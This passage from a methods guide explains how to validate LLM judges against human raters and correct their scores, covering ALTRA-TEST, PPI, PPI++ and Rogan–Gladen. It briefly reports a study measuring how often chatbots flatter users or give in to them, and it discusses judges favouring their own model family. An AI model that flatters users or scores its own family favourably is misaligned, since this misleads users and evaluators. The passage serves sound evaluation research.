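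Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort as a starting point. For values, a detailed prompt is probably safer, because toxicity ratings were more subjective than sentiment ratings and benefited from the detail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also suggest averaging the scores of two or three different models. Averaging three reduced the typical deviation from people's scores by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

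### Whether a judge can take a person's place

Even a well-designed judge sometimes disagrees with people, and a researcher can't decide whether to use it from a kappa of .6 alone. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test of whether the judge matches the other raters about as well as one human rater does. The test requires at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

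1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label does. For categories, this is the share of people who chose the same label.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
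3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus ε.
4. Repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests.
5. Count how many people the judge beats. If it beats at least half of them, it passes.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe label 100 replies to the clerk, and the researcher leaves out Anna. The judge matches Ben and Chloe better than Anna does on 20 replies, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 85% and Anna's is 80%. An allowance of 10 points lowers Anna's share to 70%, and the judge's 85% is significantly higher (t = 2.5, p = .007). The judge beats Anna even after the correction for three tests, and it passes if it also beats Ben or Chloe.

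With no allowance, the same difference of 5 points would be far from significant. A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than a person, and researchers should set the allowance before they see the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. But trying many combinations gives a judge more chances to pass by luck, so a researcher should test the passing combination again on new items. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's share in step 2 over all the people, which is more precise than counting wins when there are only three people.

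### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every item. Many datasets don't meet this condition, because crowdworkers often label only a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, a follow-up that shares all three authors of the earlier test, remove this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter who gave them:

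1. Draw a random sample of items, as large as the original set, in which some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Pick three human labels for each item and calculate the agreement among them, using Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's and calculate the agreement again.
4. Subtract the human agreement from the mixed agreement and add an allowance.
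5. Repeat many times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

For panels of three, the default allowance is:

allowance = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The test is stricter on clear tasks than on subjective ones, because the allowance shrinks as people's agreement rises. If people's agreement is .60, the allowance is .04, so a drop to .58 is within the allowance by .02. If their agreement is .90, the allowance is .01, and the same drop of .02 counts against the judge. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people's agreement is at least .2, because below that there is little shared judgement to preserve. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's ratings of logic, with a weighted kappa of .10 between people, would probably not qualify.

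Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%), although choosing the prompt by its results somewhat inflates the second figure. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passed on politeness might fail on Benevolence.

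A sample of about 100 items was often large enough, both in simulations and for judges that had passed with 300 real items. Many of those judges were probably clear cases, and a judge close to the limit would need a larger sample. The estimate of 100 also applies only to a single decision about the whole set. With 100 replies, a percentage agreement of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and if the replies are split evenly among five subject models, there are only 20 for each model.

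In many cases, replacing a person with the judge increased agreement. This may mean that the judge makes fewer careless mistakes than people. It could also mean that the judge usually gives the most common answer, which would increase agreement for the same reason that a model with only one answer can score well on closeness to a population.

### What three validations support

Three recent studies of values or social conduct report how well their judges agree with people:

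- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide whether chatbots break nine rules of social conduct, such as not flattering users and not posing as a replacement for human relationships.
- Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models which values a person in a picture holds. GPT-5.4 sorted the resulting words and phrases into six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority, or "none".
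- Poole and Jahanbakhsh used GPT-4o-mini to score how strongly their adapted advice expressed each of 19 Schwartz values, from 1 to 6.

| Study | Human check | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first check | 6 people, 90 replies | kappa .71 | kappa .76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second check | 6 people, 180 replies | kappa .65 | kappa .73 |
| Howard and colleagues | 3 people, 50 short texts | kappa .42, .53 and .63 | kappa .40 to .52 |
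| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 51 people, 3,060 ratings | correlation .48 | No figure for these replies |

These numbers don't show how the judges rank, because correlation and kappa are different measures, and a yes/no decision about one rule is easier than choosing between seven labels.

The *EUDAIMONIA* figures are good evidence that, taking all the rules together, Claude's verdicts agree with people's nearly as well as another person's would. They support the paper's broad ranking of 26 models, which broke the rules at rates from 13.8% to 67.3%. The ranking barely changed when GPT-5.4 was the judge, although GPT-5.4's kappa with people was only .44. But neither result is enough to rank models with similar rates, such as GPT-5.5 (27.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%), especially when the judge is another Claude model.

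The second check had 20 replies for each rule and found large differences:

| Rule against | People with one another | Claude Opus 4.6 with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | .90 | .95 | .85 |
| Expressing emotions | .68 | .84 | .53 |
| Giving in to the user | .57 | .42 | .50 |
| Flattery | .76 | .44 | .38 |
| Prolonging the conversation | .90 | .66 | .18 |

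Reporting how often a model flatters its users would require human raters or a better judge than Claude Opus 4.6. The judge agreed with people on flattery 70% of the time, but twenty replies per rule is too few to measure its error precisely, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

In the moral foundations study, GPT-5.4 agreed with the three human annotators slightly better than they agreed with one another. That makes it about as good as a fourth annotator, but the human standard is weak, since the annotators' agreement was only .46. They may have found the texts hard to label partly because the texts were short. When they sorted full survey questions into foundations, their agreement was .65. The annotators also wrote the study, though they didn't see GPT-5.4's labels. They labelled roughly equal numbers of texts from each of GPT-5.4's categories, so the figures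 don't show how often it is wrong when the categories appear in their actual proportions.

Howard and colleagues argue that labelling errors mostly average out over thousands of texts, but this is true only of random errors. Suppose GPT-5.4 always assigns "respect" to authority where people would assign it to care. If models mention respect more often when the picture shows a mosque than when it shows a church, the study will find a difference in authority that people wouldn't see. The check supports cautious comparisons of large averages, once researchers have looked at which words produce them.

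Poole and Jahanbakhsh's correlation of .48 is moderate, and part of it may be easy to achieve. People rated three values relevant to each situation and three that weren't, so a judge can get a positive correlation just by telling the two kinds apart. It might agree less with people on the relevant values alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call the agreement substantial because earlier studies found that people agree only moderately on such ratings, but a better benchmark would be how well people agree with each other on the same replies.

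The human ratings confirm the direction of the main result. Advice adapted by a prompt expressed the intended values 0.19 points more strongly than unadapted advice, while other values hardly changed. This supports using the judge to compare averages over many replies, but not describing a single reply as 4 out of 6 for Security or treating the difference between two values as exact.

### When a majority label is the wrong target

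Many researchers combine several people's labels into one by majority vote and score the judge against the result. This is reasonable for questions that careful readers would answer the same way, such as whether a reply mentions savings, because the vote removes people's mistakes. The method is misleading when the minority understood the reply just as well but has a different idea of the value being rated.

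Suppose five people rate whether replies to the clerk are kind. Three think kind advice is frank, two think it is reassuring, and the two groups disagree on every reply. A judge model that always sides with the three will match the majority label on 100% of the replies while contradicting two of the five raters each time.

The judge would also pass the alternative annotator test. If the researcher leaves out one of the two people who value reassurance, the judge matches three of the remaining four and the person left out matches only one, so the judge wins. If the person left out is one of the three who value frankness, the judge ties with them on every reply, which is enough to win with any allowance above zero. The judge therefore wins against all five people, including the two it always disagrees with. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for subjective tasks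 that takes minority opinions into account.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass their test without matching a smaller group's labels, and suggest running the test separately within each group. With two groups, each reply needs at least six labels, three from each group. Researchers can also ask the judge to estimate the share of people who would call a reply kind, then compare its estimate with the actual share using the distance measures for survey answers. In the example, the right answer for each reply would be 60% or 40% rather than "kind" or "unkind".

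Either approach requires researchers to know which disagreements are genuine, and repeating a few items can help them identify careless answers and non-attitudes. Researchers could also group raters by their values instead of their demographics. If raters filled in the PVQ, as they did in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, researchers could check whether the judge agrees less with people who care most about Tradition than with those who care most about Self-Direction.

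## Correcting a judge's scores with a small human sample

The human labels that show how often a judge is wrong can also correct the percentages it produces. Suppose a judge model marks 80% of a model's 1,000 replies as endorsing obedience. Researchers then draw 100 more replies at random from the same source and have both people and the judge label them:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
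| People: yes | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| People: no | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

These 100 replies are the calibration sample. The judge marked 82 of them, while people marked only 70, so the judge's figure of 80% for the other replies is probably too high as well.

### Why scoring more replies doesn't help

Two rates describe the judge's errors. Its hit rate, q1, is the share of people's "yes" replies that it also marks "yes", here 67 ÷ 70 = .957. Its correct-rejection rate, q0, is the share of people's "no" replies that it also marks "no", here 15 ÷ 30 = .5. If θ is the share of all replies that people would mark "yes", the judge's share, p, will on average be:

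p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the hits and the second is the false alarms. If θ is .70, p is .67 + .15 = .82. Scoring a million replies would bring the judge's average very close to .82 but no closer to .70. The usual 95% interval around 80% of 1,000 replies runs from 78% to 82%, and more replies would only narrow it around the wrong figure.

The error depends on the true share, θ. This judge would mark 59% of replies if the true share were 20%, and it would underestimate the share only if θ were above 92%. It also shrinks differences, so two models that are truly 20 points apart would appear about 9 points apart.

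Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a hit rate of .9 and a correct-rejection rate of .7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of that share where the two kinds of error cancelled. After correction, the interval contained the true share about 95% of the time.

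### Two corrections

The first correction solves the equation above for θ. Moving the constant to the left gives p − (1 − q0) = θ × (q0 + q1 − 1), and dividing gives:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, this is .30 ÷ .457, or about .66. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to people's. A small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

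The second correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need the two rates. It subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration sample:

θ = judge's share of the 1,000 − (judge's share of the 100 − people's share of the 100)

This gives .80 − (.82 − .70) = .68. Its uncertainty has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ 1,000 + (variance of the judge's errors) ÷ 100

The judge's error is +1 on 15 replies, −1 on 3 and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of about .166. The calibration sample therefore contributes .00166 to the variance of the corrected estimate, and the judge's scores contribute .00016. The 95% interval runs from about .60 to .76. Because more than 90% of the variance comes from the calibration sample, having the judge score another 9,000 replies would hardly narrow the interval.

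A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. All of these estimates can be written in the same form:

θ = people's share of the 100 + weight × (judge's share of the 1,000 − judge's share of the 100)

| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | .80 | .78 to .82 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | .70 | .61 to .79 |
| PPI++ | .59 | .69 | .61 to .76 |
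| PPI | 1 | .68 | .60 to .76 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1 ÷ J = 2.19 | .66 | .50 to .82 |

The judge marked 2 percentage points fewer replies in the large set than in the calibration sample, and the methods treat this gap differently. PPI lowers the human raters' figure of 70% by 2 points. Rogan–Gladen lowers it by more than 4, because a judge that understates differences would show a real drop of 4 points as about 2. PPI++ lowers it by about 1, because a 2-point gap between two random samples of this size is probably due to chance.

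The judge's thousand labels add little precision. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a PPI++ estimate is worth:

effective sample size = human labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all replies))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's, about .30 in the example. The result is about 137, so using the judge is equivalent to collecting about 37 more human labels.

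### Where the researchers disagree

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the true share differs between the calibration sample and the replies being measured. Suppose a new version of the model endorses obedience in only 40% of replies, and the judge's two rates stay the same. The judge will mark about 68% of replies as endorsing obedience. With the old calibration sample, Rogan–Gladen recovers the 40%, but PPI gives 56% and PPI++ gives 62%. Lee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true share was 50% in the test items and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration items. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

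Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prefer PPI++ or an equivalent method. They prove that when the calibration sample is a random subset of the full dataset, PPI is more precise in large samples than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. They also prove that, under the same conditions, PPI++ with the best weight is more precise than PPI. In their simulations, when the judge was right on 60% of each kind of item, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

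They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the calibration sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the raw judge's 90% interval sometimes contained the true win rate nearly every time and sometimes never did, depending on the judge and the pair of models. The corrected intervals were reliable but had very different widths:

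| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | .27 to .30 |
| PPI | .35 to .44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | .76 to .96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval .76 wide covers most of the possible range, so the method was useless here. PPI++ didn't clearly help either, since the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about .24 to .26 wide by the standard formula. These judges were often close to guessing, with J between .14 and .46.

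The two recommendations differ more in their assumptions than in their evidence. PPI++ is the better choice when people have labelled a random sample of a single set of replies. Rogan–Gladen is useful for applying old labels to the correction of scores on new replies, if the judge's two error rates haven't changed. Checking this takes new human labels, so reusing the old ones saves less labelling.

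A third group keeps the error rates for a different reason. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They first convert the limit into the judge's terms:

judge's limit = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1) × limit

If a developer wants to show that fewer than 25% of replies endorse obedience, the judge in the example must mark fewer than 61% of them "yes", or fewer than about 50% after allowing for uncertainty in the two rates. But this judge marks "yes" on half of the replies that people would mark "no", so a model that never endorsed obedience would also score about 50% and fail the test about half the time. With 100 human labels and no judge, it would pass easily. The calculation shows that the judge's false alarms are the problem, and Feng and colleagues value it for this kind of diagnosis. They acknowledge that PPI usually detects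 safe models more often. None of the practical methods did as well as a test using the judge's exact error rates, so having to estimate those rates makes the test less effective.

### Comparing two subject models

A correction can make a comparison between models worse if the judge's error rates differ between them, as self-preference could cause them to. Suppose people would call half of each of two models' replies kind, and the judge has a hit rate of .9 for both. Its correct-rejection rate is .8 for the first model but .7 for the second, which belongs to the judge's own family. The judge will mark 55% of the first model's replies as kind and 60% of the second's. A researcher who corrects both figures with the first model's rates gets 50% and 57%. The correction widens a false gap from 5 points to 7 because it divides the gap by J, the hit rate plus the correct-rejection rate minus 1, which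 is .7 here. A smaller J would widen the gap more.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, using exam questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The figures are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Maths (true difference +.003) | Biology (true difference +.048) |
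|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −.046 (−.078 to −.016) | −.127 (−.173 to −.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −.089 (−.156 to −.030) | −.330 (−.493 to −.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −.037 (−.176 to +.081) | −.002 (−.635 to +.528) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −.009 (−.084 to +.059) | +.149 (+.059 to +.237) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge ranked it lower, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge's J was only .09 for Gemma's answers, against .38 for Qwen's. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated the difference, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

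Fiedler proposes reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models to show when a shared correction may be unreliable. These figures would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in maths, where the interval for the difference in J included zero and the shared correction still produced a false gap between the models. Failing to detect a difference in J is therefore weak evidence that one calibration sample is suitable for both models. Fiedler considers PPI++ with separate labels for each model the most dependable of these methods, although the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the number of models.

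### High agreement is not a substitute for correction

Researchers often report good agreement between a judge and people, then run their statistics on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo simulated this practice with two conditions that did not really differ. For ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was between .80 and .90 on most measures, a range often called "almost perfect". For yes/no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one case a judge with a kappa of .81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time. A likely reason for false findings at high agreement is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one condition becomes statistically significant.

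The bias can also hide a real difference. In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, new instructions improve a chatbot's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, even though its agreement with people was .83. With 15 human labels per condition, the PPI++ estimate was +1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A judge scoring Benevolence would cause the same problem if it rated longer replies as more caring, and researchers could correct the bias without knowing that length caused it.

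### When the judge is too weak to help

Correcting a judge's scores removes their bias but can't add information to them. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least .4, where it typically makes a set of human labels as useful as one about 1.5 times as large. If ρ² is below .2, the judge adds almost nothing. For yes/no labels, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about .6 and .43. The obedience judge falls between them, with a ρ² of .30 and a kappa of .52.

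The nine-point ratings of workplace tasks collected from workers are a harder case. After recalibration, the best of the 33 judge set-ups explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Lyu and Thompson simulated what would happen if people had rated only 5% to 50% of the tasks and judges had rated all the responses:

- Full-weight PPI made the estimate worse than human ratings alone, with a standard deviation up to 1.8 times as large. If a judge's scores are nearly unrelated to people's, its errors vary more than people's ratings do, and PPI brings that variation into the estimate.
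- With a tuned weight, as in PPI++, the standard deviation was between .96 and 1.02 times that of human ratings alone. At 8.5%, the largest possible reduction is about 4%.
- When the researchers also used the human labels to recalibrate the judge's scores, the intervals were wider than with human ratings alone at every sample size.

The weakness may be partly due to noise in single ratings, and the same judges might explain more of the variation in an average of five ratings. But a researcher with one rating per reply would face the same limit, and many ratings of values are at least as noisy.

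A correction has to be designed for the figure that will be reported, just as a test of a judge does. Lyu and Thompson adjusted each judge's scores to predict workers' ratings, then counted responses at 7 or above as acceptable. The adjusted scores had almost exactly the right average, but the acceptable share was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points, because adjusted scores from a weak judge cluster near the average. Predicting the probability that each response was acceptable reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant based on the human labels did equally well without any judge, so an accurate overall percentage doesn't show that the judge contributed anything.

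Stronger judges on easier tasks can do better. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. Under their formula, a judge equally accurate on both kinds of reply must be right at least 85% of the time when the true share is 50%, and at least 89% when it is 80%. None of seven judges met the conditions on Chatbot Arena votes, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini met them. Judgements of values are probably more like the Arena votes, since they also depend on who is asked.

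### How to use the human labels

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty labels are enough for the statistical methods to work, but not for a precise answer. They give a margin of error of about 18 points for a share near 50%, and a judge with a ρ² of .4 reduces it to about 14.

The replies that people label must be a random sample. When comparing models on the same questions, researchers should have people label every model's reply to each sampled question. As in any test of a judge, they should refine the judge's prompt on replies outside this sample, or the correction will be too small.

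Lee and colleagues suggest choosing how many of the labelled replies are ones that people mark "yes" (m1) and "no" (m0), to make the Rogan–Gladen interval narrower. When the judge is accurate, the best ratio is roughly:

m0 ÷ m1 = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √((1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1))

For the judge of obedience, this gives about 46 "no" and 54 "yes" replies instead of 30 and 70, and narrows the interval by about a tenth. But nobody knows which replies people will mark "no" until people have read the replies. Using the judge to find likely "no" replies requires weighting the results, as with rare values, and deliberately unbalancing the sample also breaks the random sampling that PPI needs. A simple random sample is usually the better choice, except for rare values.

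Labels with more than two categories need more human data. The Rogan–Gladen method can be extended to several categories with a table of how often the judge mistakes each label for each of the others. For the ten Schwartz values, that table contains 90 separate error rates, far too many to estimate from 100 replies. Correcting each value separately as a yes/no label is more practical. For numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 6, PPI and PPI++ use the same subtraction as before.

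### What the corrections assume about values

PPI assumes that the calibration replies resemble the target replies in every way that affects the judge's average error. Rogan–Gladen allows the true share to change but assumes that the two error rates stay fixed. Both assumptions can easily fail for values. A judge might detect obedience in the phrase "follow the rules" but miss it in a polite refusal to criticise a parent. If the calibration sample contains mostly workplace questions and the target contains mostly family ones, the hit rate estimated from the sample will be wrong for the target. A change in language or reply length can cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, which requires enough human labels in each group.

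The corrected figure also depends on the views of the people who labelled the sample. Suppose a different group of raters had marked 55 of the 100 replies as endorsing obedience instead of 70. PPI would then give .80 − (.82 − .55) = .53 instead of .68, with the same replies and the same judge. Neither interval reflects this difference, because each covers only chance variation in which replies were drawn. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that biases in the human labels carry over into the result of their test.

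Careless labels cause a similar error. If people would mark 70% of replies "yes" after careful reading but get one label in ten wrong at random, they will mark 66%, and the correction will shift the judge's score toward 66%. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Where people understand obedience differently, researchers can still have several raters judge each labelled reply and use PPI++ to estimate the average share of people who would mark a reply "yes".

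### What a report should state

Fiedler, Arawjo, and Lyu and Thompson each provide a reporting checklist. For a study of values, the most useful items are:

- the quantity estimated, including whose judgement counts as correct, such as "the share of replies that British adults would say endorse obedience"
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and which data the researchers used to refine them
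- how they chose the replies for human labelling, how many came from each subject model, who labelled them, how far the raters agreed and how disagreements were settled
- the judge's raw figure, the figure from human labels alone and the corrected figure, with intervals and the name of the correction
- the judge's hit rate and correct-rejection rate for each subject model, with intervals, and whether the models share a calibration sample
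- the effective sample size, which shows whether the judge was worth using
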